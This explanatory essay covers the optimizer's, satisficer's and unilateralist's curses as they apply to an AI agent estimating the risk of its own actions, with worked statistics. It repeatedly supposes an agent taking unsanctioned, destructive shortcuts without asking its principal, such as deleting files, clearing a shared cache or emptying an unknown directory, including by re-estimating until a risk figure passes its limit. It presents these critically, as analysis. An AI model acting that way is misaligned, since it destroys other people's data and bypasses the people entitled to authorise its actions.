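# The optimizer's curse in an AI agent's estimates of the risk of its own actions

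## What is the optimizer's curse, and how does it reach an agent's judgement of risk?

The optimizer's curse is a statistical bias in decisions based on estimates. When someone chooses the option with the best estimate from among several, it turns out worse than estimated on average, even if the estimates are unbiased on the whole. Economists and statisticians have studied the effect for more than fifty years, mostly in bidding and investment. It also applies to AI systems that act autonomously and judge the risk of their own actions.

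Suppose an overnight software build fails because the disk is full, and an engineer asks an AI system to get it to finish. The system could delete old log files, clear a cache that other teams share, or move a backup to another machine. Each option has a 2% chance of destroying data that somebody needs, but the system doesn't know this. It estimates the risk at 1% for the log files, 2% for the cache and 4% for the backup, so it deletes the log files, taking a 2% risk while believing the risk is 1%. If it made the same judgement in the same situation a thousand times, it would expect ten losses and cause about twenty.

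An *agent* is an AI system, like this one, that chooses and carries out actions through tools over many steps. Its *principal*, here the engineer, is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who can authorise its actions. Its *candidate actions* are the ones it considers before it chooses, here deleting, clearing and moving. An *unsanctioned action* is one that no principal has authorised, whether or not anyone expressly forbade it. The engineer asked for a finished build and authorised none of the candidate actions, so any of them would be unsanctioned. A *risk estimate* is the agent's own figure or rating for how likely and how severe the harm from an action is. In the example the harm is fixed as the loss of the data, so the estimate is just the probability of that loss.

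The *estimation error* is the gap between an estimate and the true value. Small probabilities are easiest to compare by ratio, so we can measure the error of a risk estimate in powers of ten (log10). An estimate of half the true risk then has an error of −0.30, and an estimate of double the true risk has an error of +0.30. On that scale the agent's errors are −0.30, 0 and +0.30, which average to zero. An *unbiased estimate* is one whose errors average to zero before anyone uses it to make a choice. Strictly, being unbiased is a property of a method of estimating over many uses, so three estimates can't establish it, but they do illustrate the mechanism. In plain percentages the agent's estimates average 2.33%, which is slightly too cautious, but the estimate it acted on is half the true risk.

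### Highest value and lowest risk

Most of the literature is about value rather than risk. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision-maker who estimates the value of each option, chooses the one with the highest estimate, and takes that estimate at face value. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because the error is in its favour, and choosing the highest estimate selects for both. The chosen option is therefore worth less, on average, than its estimate, and the average shortfall is called the *expected disappointment*.

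Choosing the lowest estimated cost or risk is the same problem as choosing the highest estimated value, with the sign of every number reversed, so any result about one carries over to the other. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk favours actions that are safe and also actions whose danger it has underestimated. Its estimate for the chosen action is therefore, on average, below the true risk.

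The proof is short. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, give it for values; for risks it runs as follows. Call the truly safest action *s* and the action the agent chooses *c*. The true risk of *c* is at least as high as that of *s*, because *s* is the safest. The estimate for *c* is at least as low as the estimate for *s*, because otherwise the agent would not have chosen *c*. So estimate minus truth for *c* can never exceed estimate minus truth for *s*:

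estimate(*c*) − truth(*c*) ≤ estimate(*s*) − truth(*s*)

The facts determine which action is *s* before the agent estimates anything, so if the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages to zero. The left-hand side must then average to zero or less, and strictly less if there is some chance that the agent picks an action other than *s*. The argument also requires that the estimates be imperfect and that the agent choose according to them, but the errors may be correlated and need not follow a bell curve.

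The agent may still have chosen well. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) makes this point about decision trees, where the optimizer may well pick the best available branch even though a naive estimate of what that branch will deliver is too high. With three equally risky ways to free disk space, the agent lost nothing by preferring the log files to the backup. The error matters when the agent uses the same estimate to decide whether it may act at all. Suppose the agent follows a *threshold rule*, which lets it act whenever its estimated risk falls below a fixed limit, in this case 1.5%. The true risk of every candidate action is above the limit, so a correct estimate would have sent the agent back to the engineer. But the agent uses the lowest of its estimates, which is below the limit, and so it acts.

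### From oil leases to an AI textbook

The idea came from three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell published a paper on competitive bidding in high-risk situations. According to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, their employer had once won everything it bid on at a lease sale and was short of money for a couple of years afterwards, and the engineers' job was to prevent a repeat. Thaler (1988) explains their reasoning in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for the drilling rights to one tract, which is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own experts. Even if the experts are right on average, some will guess far too high, and their company will tend to win. Bids varied widely at the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million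 and the second-highest bids totalled $370 million.

It is less clear how much money the bidders lost. Thaler reports an analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, by Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen, in which 62% were dry and the average lease lost money. A second analysis of the same sales, by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, used a lower discount rate and found profits, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Thaler distinguishes two senses in which a winner can be "cursed". It can lose money outright, or, more mildly, the tract can be worth less than the company's experts estimated, which can happen even if the company makes a profit. The milder sense is the one that applies outside auctions.

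Brown (1974) described the same effect within a single firm. If a company studies many capital projects and adopts a few, the adopted projects' revenues will tend to fall short of the projections, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects studied. Ten years later Harrison and March generalised this to "postdecision surprise", which they expected wherever a decision involves great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it hires, but the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations.

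Smith and Winkler gave the effect its present name in 2006, proved it for a general decision problem and proposed a Bayesian correction. Their result requires only one decision-maker with a list of estimates, not an auction with rival bidders. By 2009 the effect had appeared in a standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A passage from that edition, quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), considers options that all have a true value of zero and finds that, with three options, the disappointment is about 85% of the standard deviation of the errors. The effect is relevant to AI because the field holds that a rational agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, given its knowledge, as Russell and Song put it in *Rational Decisions*, a set of lecture slides from a Berkeley course. An agent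 that does this with estimates in place of the true utilities is the decision-maker Smith and Winkler described.

### One system in every role

In the older settings, an estimate usually passed through someone else before anyone acted on it. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö divide a decision into three phases: identifying the alternatives, estimating their values, and selecting the one with the best estimate. Their main data come from road contracts in California, where different parties handled these phases. Contractors estimated what a job would cost and submitted bids, and the state transport department, Caltrans, chose among them. Caltrans engineers also estimated each job's cost from quantities and published prices, without reference to the bids.

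Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, models a firm in a similar way. Staff report an estimate of a new policy's profitability to a boss who knows roughly how such policies tend to turn out. The boss discounts the estimate and adopts the policy only if it looks clearly better than the status quo. The boss need not understand the statistics. Rasmusen notes that a boss could reach the right degree of caution for the wrong reason, such as believing that staff grow attached to their projects, or could simply raise the required margin until the adopted policies stop disappointing.

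An AI agent working alone thinks of the candidate actions, estimates their risk, picks one and carries it out, perhaps within seconds, and nobody else has to see the estimate first. The engineer with the full disk might have thought 1% a little low for deleting files on a shared machine, but never gets the chance to check it. There is also no cost figure from another office to compare with the estimate. The agent also decides how many candidate actions to consider, and the expected disappointment grows with that number.

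An agent may not learn caution from experience either, because rare harms give little feedback. If the true risk is 2% per task, an agent will get through fifty tasks without a loss about 36% of the time. If the risk were 1%, it would do so about 61% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence for the lower risk. People learn slowly even when the feedback is much richer. In an experiment that Thaler describes, 69 business students played a bidding game with a built-in winner's curse twenty times, for money. They learned after each round what they had won or lost, but only five worked out how to avoid the curse.

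Two things weaken this contrast. First, an agent that has estimated 1%, 2% and 4% for similar actions has some evidence that its estimates are noisy, and it could take that into account. Second, a developer can separate the roles by having another system check the estimate or by making the agent ask before it acts. The worry is about agents that have no such safeguards, or that go ahead without asking.

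### Wishful thinking and deception

The optimizer's curse can arise even when no individual estimate is at fault. Each of the agent's estimates about the full disk could be an honest best guess, and someone who audited them one at a time would find no bias or dishonesty. When results fall short of forecasts, however, people tend to suspect the forecaster. Rasmusen cites a survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 firms in which 80% thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high; 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience. Both explanations assume the estimates were faulty before anyone chose among them.

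Selection can push error in the opposite direction from the bias already in the estimates, as a classroom experiment shows. Bazerman and Samuelson, whose results Thaler summarises, auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8.00. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Selecting the highest bid more than offset the students' tendency to guess too low.

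The same question has been disputed for public works. A series of well-known papers by Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that transport projects cost more and deliver less than their planners predict, and attributed this to deliberate misrepresentation. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, replied that selection alone can produce the same pattern even when the predictions are unbiased, though this does not establish that selection was the actual cause. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimate the contributions of bias and selection in their 5,610 Californian contracts, where selection favoured low estimates, since the lowest bidder won 86% of them. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion, and the finished work cost $27.65 billion. Their model attributes 24% of the overrun to bias in the original bids and 67% to selection, with the rest unexplained. The margins are wide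 (0 to 45% for bias, 49 to 82% for selection), and the model assumes that the errors in different bids are independent. Still, correcting only for dishonest or over-optimistic bidding would probably have left most of the overrun in place.

An agent can suffer from both. Suppose it underrates every risk by half, so that its estimates for the full disk are 0.5%, 1% and 2%. It deletes the log files at an estimated 0.5%, which is a quarter of the true risk. Its total error is −0.60 in powers of ten, of which −0.30 was there before it compared the options and −0.30 came from picking the lowest estimate. If it had thought of only one way to free the space, it would have had nothing to choose between, and any error would have been its ordinary error about that action.

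The agent may also delete the files without estimating anything, because deleting files is what usually comes next when a disk is full. The data is still lost, but selection had no estimate to distort, so correcting the agent's estimates would not have prevented the loss.

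## How large is the error when an agent picks the action it rates safest?

When the agent with the full disk chose the log files, it understated the risk by half, and it had compared only three actions. The error can be much larger or smaller. It grows with the noise in the agent's estimates and with the number of candidate actions, and it shrinks if the actions' true risks differ or if the estimates share the same mistakes.

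### The proof in one line

The earlier proof was about risks. Written for values, it fits on one line. If "best" is the option with the highest true value, "chosen" is the one with the highest estimate, and the estimates are unbiased, then on average

estimate(chosen) ≥ estimate(best) = value(best) ≥ value(chosen)

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, holds the true values fixed when taking these averages, so the result applies to any particular list of options. For risks, every inequality reverses. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, use Jensen's inequality to reach the same conclusion about minimising an estimated loss. Here, the inequality means that the average of the lowest of several estimates can't exceed the lowest of their averages.

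The line also shows that, on average, the agent understates the risk of its chosen action by the sum of two gaps. The first is how far the chosen action's estimate falls below the estimate for the truly safest action, and the second is how far the chosen action's true risk exceeds that of the safest action. Neither gap can be negative, so the bias is zero only if both are always zero. That happens if the estimates are exact, if one action is so much safer than the rest that no estimation error could change the agent's choice, or if every estimate is wrong by the same amount. In the disk example, all the true risks were equal, so the whole error came from the gap between the estimates.

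### More options, larger errors

To put a number on the bias we need to assume something about the errors. The usual starting point is that they are independent, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and have the same standard deviation, and that all the options are equally good. The chosen option's error is then simply the most favourable of *k* random draws, where *k* is the number of options. In units of the standard deviation, its average size is

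m(*k*) = *k* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the density of the normal curve at an error of size *x*, and Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) is the probability that the other *k*−1 errors are all smaller. The factor *k* is there because any of the options could have the largest error. The formula is a special case of one in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), which covers every position in the ranking. The integral has no simple general solution, so people evaluate it numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values up to *k* = 200, which can be multiplied by the standard deviation to get the answer for any level of noise.

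Suppose every candidate action carries a true risk of 1%, and the agent's errors have a standard deviation of half a power of ten, a noise level assumed for illustration. About two thirds of its estimates then lie between 0.32% and 3.2%. The first two columns below hold for any normally distributed errors, and the other two show the results for this agent.

| Candidate actions | Average error of the chosen one, in standard deviations | Factor by which the agent understates the risk | Typical estimate for the chosen action |
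|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.6 | 0.38% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.9 | 0.17% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 10.5 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.9 | 0.06% |

For ten actions, the error is 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 powers of ten, or a factor of 10^0.77 ≈ 5.9. The factors and the typical estimates are geometric means because they come from averaging powers of ten and converting back.

As in the disk example, the agent looks too cautious when its estimates are averaged as plain percentages. A single estimate averages 1.94%, because an upward error adds more percentage points than an equally large downward error removes. But the lowest of three such estimates averages only 0.54%.

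The error in individual cases varies widely around these averages. With one candidate action, the agent underrates the risk by a factor of ten or more about 2% of the time. With ten candidates, it underrates the risk of the action it picks by that much about 21% of the time, and with thirty, about half the time.

The number of options matters less than the noise. Going from ten options to a hundred raises the factor from 5.9 to 17.9, while doubling the standard deviation to a full power of ten raises it to about 35 with only ten options. The common approximation √(2 ln *k*) overstates the bias for short lists. For ten options, it gives 2.15 standard deviations instead of 1.54, which would increase the factor from 5.9 to about 12.

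### When the actions really differ

The error is largest when all the actions are equally risky, because the agent then picks the one with the most favourable estimation error. If the true risks differ, the chosen action's error can't be more favourable than that, so the table gives an upper limit as long as its other assumptions hold.

Smith and Winkler simulated what happens below it. They took three alternatives whose true values were a fixed distance apart and whose estimates had a standard deviation of one. Their published figures were wrong, however. A consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed the mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced it to their simulation model and issued new figures:

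| Distance between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment as published | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper's figures suggested that the curse nearly vanished once the options were two standard deviations apart. The corrected figure for the disappointment at that distance is about four times as large. The old figures still appear in later work, such as Ben-Haim's lecture notes, which reproduce them twelve years after the correction.

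In the risk example, a distance of one standard deviation corresponds to true risks of about 0.32%, 1% and 3.2%. The agent would pick the safest of these actions 73% of the time, but would still understate the risk of its choice by a factor of about 1.9 on average. Part of the error comes from the times it picks the wrong action. But the right action is also more likely to be picked when its estimate happens to be too low, so there is some bias even when the agent chooses correctly.

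Real candidates seldom sit at neat intervals. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates whose true values are themselves scattered along a bell curve. If *s* is the standard deviation of the true values and *e* that of the errors specific to each candidate, then

expected disappointment = m(*k*) × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

When *s* = 0, this reduces to the worst case. If the true risks of ten actions vary by half a power of ten, and the agent's estimates err by the same amount, the agent understates the risk of the action it picks by a factor of 3.5, compared with 5.9 in the worst case.

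Hu and Tang also tested the model's predictions on AI systems. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each round, the language model proposed four new versions, scored them on a small set of test items and kept the top scorer if it beat the current version. The researchers then scored the results on 600 items that weren't used to choose between versions. For changes accepted in the first round, the apparent gain exceeded the real one by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 test items, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 items the overstatement was 3.2 points against a predicted 3.8, and with 256 it was 0.1 against 1.3. These predictions include the extra bias that comes from keeping only apparent improvements.

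Some individual predictions were less accurate than the averages suggest. On one task the model predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points and the actual figure was 12.9, while on another it predicted 5.9 and the actual figure was 1.9. Each of those figures is based on only four to six accepted changes. A pre-registered study by Hu and Tang examined complete runs in which the system reused one test set for up to twenty rounds. Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The curse is therefore large in systems that choose among their own proposals on little evidence. But these systems had measured scores, whereas an agent that rates the risk of deleting a file usually has only its own judgement, and nobody has measured the noise in that judgement in this way.

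### Choosing on benefit as well as harm

An agent is more likely to weigh each action's benefit against its harm and pick the one with the highest estimated net value than to pick the safest action regardless of what it achieves. This favours actions whose benefits the agent has overestimated and whose harms it has underestimated.

Suppose an agent estimates the benefit and harm of each action in hours of work gained or lost. The errors in these two estimates are independent, with standard deviations of 3 hours for benefit and 4 hours for harm. The error in the net value then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 hours. With ten equally good options, the chosen one looks better than it is by an average of 5 × 1.54, or about 7.7 hours.

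The bias divides between benefit and harm in proportion to the variances, 9 and 16. Understated harm therefore accounts for 16/25 of it, about 4.9 hours, and overstated benefit for the remaining 2.8. If the agent had chosen on harm alone, it would have understated the harm by about 6.2 hours, so weighing benefits as well reduced the error in the harm estimate by only about a fifth.

In general, the bias on harm is m(*k*) × *h*² / √(*b*² + *h*²), where *b* and *h* are the standard deviations of the errors in benefit and harm. This has the same form as Hu and Tang's formula because, in both cases, errors about harm affect the choice less when something else also affects it, whether a real difference between the actions or a mistake about their benefits. An agent that estimates benefits precisely but harms imprecisely gets the least protection, since nearly the whole bias falls on harm when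 *b* is close to zero.

The errors may also be correlated. An agent that favors a plan could overestimate its benefits and underestimate the harm it could do. If the correlation between those two mistakes is 0.5, the total bias in the example rises to about 9.4 hours, and the part that comes from underestimating harm rises to 5.6 hours.

### Errors that every option shares

Suppose the agent wrongly believes that last night's backup succeeded. Deleting the log files, clearing the cache and moving the old backup are then all riskier than the agent thinks. If the mistake lowers every risk estimate by the same factor, the order of the estimates doesn't change, and the agent picks the same action it would have picked without the mistake. Choosing the action with the lowest estimate therefore doesn't select for a shared error.

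In an example by Smith and Winkler, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the higher estimate overstates the value by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always identical, both estimates are too high or both are too low, with equal probability, so the average overstatement is zero. If the errors always have opposite signs, the agent always picks the estimate that is too high and overstates the value by the full fixed amount.

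Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get the averages for equally correlated normal draws from those for independent ones. If the errors are normal and a fraction ρ of their variance is common to all the options, the expected disappointment is exactly √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. Having three quarters of the variance in common therefore halves the bias on the log scale. The agent that compared ten actions would then understate the risk of its chosen action by a factor of 2.4 instead of 5.9.

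In most cases, candidate actions probably share some of their estimation error. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 40 to 56% of the error variance was common to the candidates in a round, because the system compared them all with the same current version on the same items. If an agent generates thirty variants of one command, the bias should likewise be much smaller than the table gives for thirty independent actions.

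Having errors in common doesn't make the chosen estimate more accurate. In the example where three quarters of the variance is shared, the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.43 powers of ten, so it commonly makes every estimate too high or too low by a factor of 2.7. It averages to zero over many tasks only if it is pessimistic as often as it is optimistic. If the agent always assumes that backups work, the resulting error exists before it compares any options, and comparing fewer wouldn't reduce it. A shared error can also lead the agent to act when it should have asked the engineer, because asking doesn't depend on the backup.

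### A hazard the agent never thought of

The errors considered so far are noise, scattered evenly around the true risk on the log scale. An overlooked hazard, by contrast, always makes the estimate too low, by an amount that depends on how bad the hazard is, regardless of how much the agent's other estimates vary.

Suppose an agent knows what could go wrong with nine actions and correctly estimates the risk of each at 1%. The tenth action is to empty a directory it knows nothing about. It sees no problem with this, so it estimates the risk at 0.1%, but a billing system reads from the directory and the true risk is 20%. The agent picks the tenth action and understates its risk by a factor of 200, or 2.3 powers of ten. Its average error across all ten actions is only 0.23 powers of ten. Picking the lowest estimate led the agent to the one action whose risk it had already underestimated out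 of ignorance.

The proof still holds in this example because it requires only that the estimate for the truly safest action be unbiased. Both gaps are easy to see, since the chosen action's estimated risk is a tenth of the safest action's and its true risk is twenty times the safest action's. The normal model does not fit this example, because if errors had a standard deviation of half a power of ten, an error this large would occur about once in half a million estimates.

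More careful estimation of the same sort wouldn't help either, because the example has no noise to reduce. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove a similar point about statistical models used to choose policies. A model with the wrong structure can fit past data well and still be badly wrong about decisions unlike those in the data, and an optimizer may favour those decisions. The predicted improvement can then exceed the real one by any amount. Evaluating the policy with a second model trained on separate data doesn't solve the problem, because the second model can have the same wrong structure and make the same mistake.

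Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, in a setting where no policy could do better than chance at getting them into work. The standard model-based evaluation still reported gains of around 60%, within the range of 22 to 75% that published studies had claimed for real programmes. This doesn't show that the real gains were false, and one of the research teams has since developed estimates that don't rely on such a model. These policies weren't AI agents judging their own actions, but the mechanism requires only systematic mistakes and an optimizer free to choose options where they are large.

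An agent therefore can't use the table's factors as a safety margin unless noise is the only source of error in its estimates. If it multiplied its 0.1% estimate for emptying the directory by the factor for ten options, it would get 0.59%. That is still lower than its estimate for any of the other nine actions, so it would empty the directory anyway.

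## Why are unsanctioned actions especially likely to look safer than they are?

The calculations so far assumed that the agent's risk estimates were equally noisy for every candidate action. In practice, an agent knows some of its options much better than others, and the ones it knows best are often those its principal has authorised. Suppose the engineer's team has a written procedure for dealing with a full disk by moving the build to a spare machine. The move takes an hour, and of the thousands done so far, about 1% have lost data that somebody needed. The agent can also think of shortcuts, such as clearing the shared cache. Nobody has authorised these, and the agent has no record of how they turn out, so it has to guess their risk.

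Suppose also that each shortcut really carries a 5% risk and that the errors in the agent's guesses have a standard deviation of half a power of ten. The agent takes a shortcut only if it puts the risk below 1%, the known risk of the procedure. If it knew the true risks, it would follow the procedure every time. Because it relies on guesses, it will sometimes take a shortcut, and whenever it does, it has understated the risk by at least a factor of five.

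### Noisy estimates win comparisons

Because the procedure has a long record, the agent's estimate for it stays close to 1%. The guess for a shortcut could easily be 1.6% or 16%, and occasionally 0.5%. High guesses are as common as low ones, but they have no effect because the agent then drops the shortcut. Rasmusen similarly notes that a bad measurement can also make a firm's project look worse than it is, but the firm would reject that project anyway.

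Yudkowsky's *Goodness estimate biaser*, a 2016 wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI system that chooses among twenty plans. Its estimates of the plans' value have little noise for ten of them and a lot for the other ten, so picking the highest estimate favours the noisy plans. The entry gives no figures, but if twenty actions are equally risky, and the errors in their estimated risk have a standard deviation of 0.1 powers of ten for half of them and 0.5 for the rest, the lowest estimate belongs to one of the noisier actions about 99% of the time.

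An agent may still choose well if its estimates are all equally noisy, but if some are noisier than others, its choices get worse as well as its estimates. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, simulates a charity evaluator choosing among thirty programmes. The programmes' true effects came from the same distribution, but the estimates for fifteen "speculative" programmes had errors four times as large as those for the rest. The top-ranked programme was speculative 93% of the time, and about 70% of the evaluator's choices between the best speculative programme and the best ordinary one were wrong. An evaluator who ignored the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

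A standard deviation of half a power of ten may be low for guesses about rare harms. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) uses two powers of ten in a simulation of how people rank threats to humanity, based on how widely forecasters disagree. Because the simulated researcher looks for the largest risk, the top threat is overestimated rather than underestimated, typically by a factor of 60,000. titotal stresses that the parameters are highly uncertain, and there is far more evidence for estimating the risk of deleted files than the risk of human extinction. But in both cases, errors in small probabilities tend to multiply, so the estimate of a poorly understood risk can be wrong by a large factor.

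Unsanctioned actions are also likely to be poorly understood. People tend to authorise actions they have checked and found safe, and to forbid or block those they know to be dangerous. Many of the other actions open to the agent are therefore ones nobody has examined.

### When the shortcut is the familiar route

Unsanctioned actions tend to look safer than they are, but not always. An agent that deletes without permission some temporary files it created an hour ago knows the risk quite well. Conversely, if the engineer has authorised a migration tool that nobody on the team has used before, the noise is in the estimate for the authorised route, and the agent may choose that route because it has underrated the danger. Rasmusen's case for caution about new policies depends on the same difference in uncertainty. It requires that the firm know how profitable its current policy is, and it fails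 if the firm is equally unsure about both policies.

Language models may also be less drawn to unfamiliar options than the argument suggests. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) measured separately how predicted value and uncertainty influenced a model's choices. The models didn't seek out uncertain candidates. A reasoning model mostly picked candidates close to those already in its context, more so than any of the statistical search methods except one that makes random changes to the current best. An agent that behaved this way with a full disk would mostly try variants of commands it had already seen, and would make fewer wild guesses. It could still favour an option with a noisy risk estimate without seeking uncertainty, because a single low guess of the risk is enough to make that option look safe.

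### What gets under a fixed limit

For a shortcut to get under the 1% limit, the agent's guess must be too low by a factor of five, or 0.70 powers of ten. That is 1.4 standard deviations, and an error at least that favourable occurs about 8% of the time. If the agent considers ten shortcuts and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.081)^10 ≈ 57%

With twenty shortcuts it is 82%. The average estimate for a shortcut that passes is about 0.6% (a geometric mean), about one-eighth of the true risk.

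The chance that at least one of ten shortcuts passes rises from about 3% when the noise has a standard deviation of a quarter of a power of ten to 94% when it has a standard deviation of a full power of ten. The shortcuts are equally dangerous either way. The less the agent knows about them, the more likely it is to find one it considers safe enough.

Marks (2013) named this effect in *The Satisficer's Curse*. A satisficer accepts an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best, and the curse is that an option chosen because its estimate clears a threshold is worse, on average, than its estimate suggests. Marks calls it more general than the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It requires neither rival bidders nor a second option, since an agent that considers only one action still makes a selection error if it takes the action only when the estimated risk is low enough.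 Hu and Tang consider a similar case, where a system tests a single change to itself that is harmful by one standard deviation of the test's noise. If the system keeps the change only when it looks like an improvement, the changes it keeps look better than they are by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. The shortcut is 1.4 standard deviations on the wrong side of its limit, so the corresponding figure is 1.85.

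The size of the curse depends on how risky the action really is. This table uses the same 1% limit and the same half power of ten of noise:

| True risk | Chance that the estimate is below 1% | Typical estimate when it is | Factor by which it understates the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.09% | 1.07 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.40% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 8% | 0.59% | 8.4 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 0.70% | 29 |

The limit keeps out most of the dangerous actions and hardly distorts the estimates for actions well inside it. But among the actions that pass, the typical estimate is between 0.4% and 0.7% whether the true risk is 1%, 5% or 20%. An estimate in that range is therefore little help in telling a borderline action from a very dangerous one.

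### If the guesses go wrong together

The figures of 57% and 82% apply when the errors in the guesses are independent. Shared mistakes, like the one about the backup, lower both figures. When half of the error variance is shared by the ten shortcuts, the chance that at least one passes falls from 57% to about 35%. When three quarters is shared, it falls to about 25%, and when the errors are identical, it is 8%, the same as for a single shortcut.

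On average, 0.8 of the ten shortcuts pass in every case. With shared errors, the agent usually finds nothing it considers safe enough, but when it does, it tends to approve several dangerous actions together. This matters a good deal if the agent carries them all out, but little if it needs only one.

### Searching until something passes

An agent can get ten chances at a passing risk estimate by considering shortcuts one at a time, estimating the risk of each and thinking of another if it rejects the last. By the ninth attempt, it is more likely than not to have found one that passes, even though it applied its risk limit every time.

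Hu and Tang prove that a self-improving system can get worse over time even though every change it accepts looks like an improvement. This happens if all the changes it proposes are equally harmful and it tests each batch on new items, keeping whichever changes appear to help. Their Qwen models came fairly close to these conditions. After the first rewrite of a crude instruction, only 4 to 39% of further rewrites improved on the current version. When a newer Qwen model started from an already good instruction and judged its rewrites on 16 test items, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On items not used for selection, its accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second.

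Their experiments also suggest that scoring each version on the same items may slow this process. Part of the current version's score is luck, so a later version scored on the same items has to beat an inflated score. With 16 items, changes accepted after an earlier success overstated their gain by 5.2 points, while a model that assumes new items each time predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang consider this consistent with such an effect but don't claim to have isolated it. If an agent had accepted one shortcut at an estimated risk of 0.6% and required the next to look even safer, it would accept a shortcut with a true risk of 5% only about 3% of the time. A fixed limit of 1% has no such effect, and the agent starts afresh with each new idea.

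### Asking the same question again

The agent can also estimate the risk of a single action more than once. Suppose it considers clearing the cache, estimates a 4% chance of loss, then rereads the command and estimates again. If it re-estimates only after high answers and acts on the first low one, ten independent estimates give it the same 57% chance of getting under the limit. This stopping rule biases the result even if the agent makes each estimate honestly.

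This is worse than searching through different shortcuts because the agent discards evidence about the action it is going to take. The average of ten independent estimates would have an error of only 0.16 powers of ten and would fall below 1% about once in 200,000 attempts. If the agent had kept its earlier answers and averaged them, it would almost certainly have found that clearing the cache was too dangerous.

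An agent's repeated estimates probably aren't independent, though. If it misunderstands what the cache is for on the first reading, it is likely to misunderstand it on the tenth. If the estimates share three quarters of their error variance, there is a 25% chance that at least one of ten will fall under the limit. Averaging them would also help much less than if they were independent, because it reduces only the part of the error that varies between estimates.

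### Many agents, one shared cache

Suppose that twenty agents work for different teams, all have access to the cache, and each considers clearing it. Each makes one independent estimate of the risk and acts if the result is below 1%. The chance that at least one agent clears the cache is again 82%, even though the estimates are unbiased and nineteen of the agents may have decided against it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several agents want only what is good for everyone, and each can undertake an initiative alone. If *p* is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance reaches about 50% with only four agents if the initiative's true value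 is below zero by one standard deviation of the noise in their estimates. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to improve, but the most favourable estimate gets worse, and that estimate decides whether the initiative goes ahead.

Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. He reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm", which closely resembles an agent's low estimate of its own action's risk.

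An agent that knows it is in this position can compensate by requiring a more favourable estimate before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which the true values and the noise both have a standard deviation of one. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but two agents should each require at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. To set the threshold, each agent has to know or guess how many others could act. An agent working for one team may not know that nineteen others can clear the same cache.

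Whether unilateral action does more harm than good overall is disputed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support more conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. They reply that people may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. That could also hold for AI agents if they generally overrate risks. If the twenty agents' guesses were three times too high on average, the chance that one of them would clear the cache would fall from 82% to about 17%. The reply therefore depends on how cautious agents are, and it doesn't support unilateral action by agents whose estimates are right on average.

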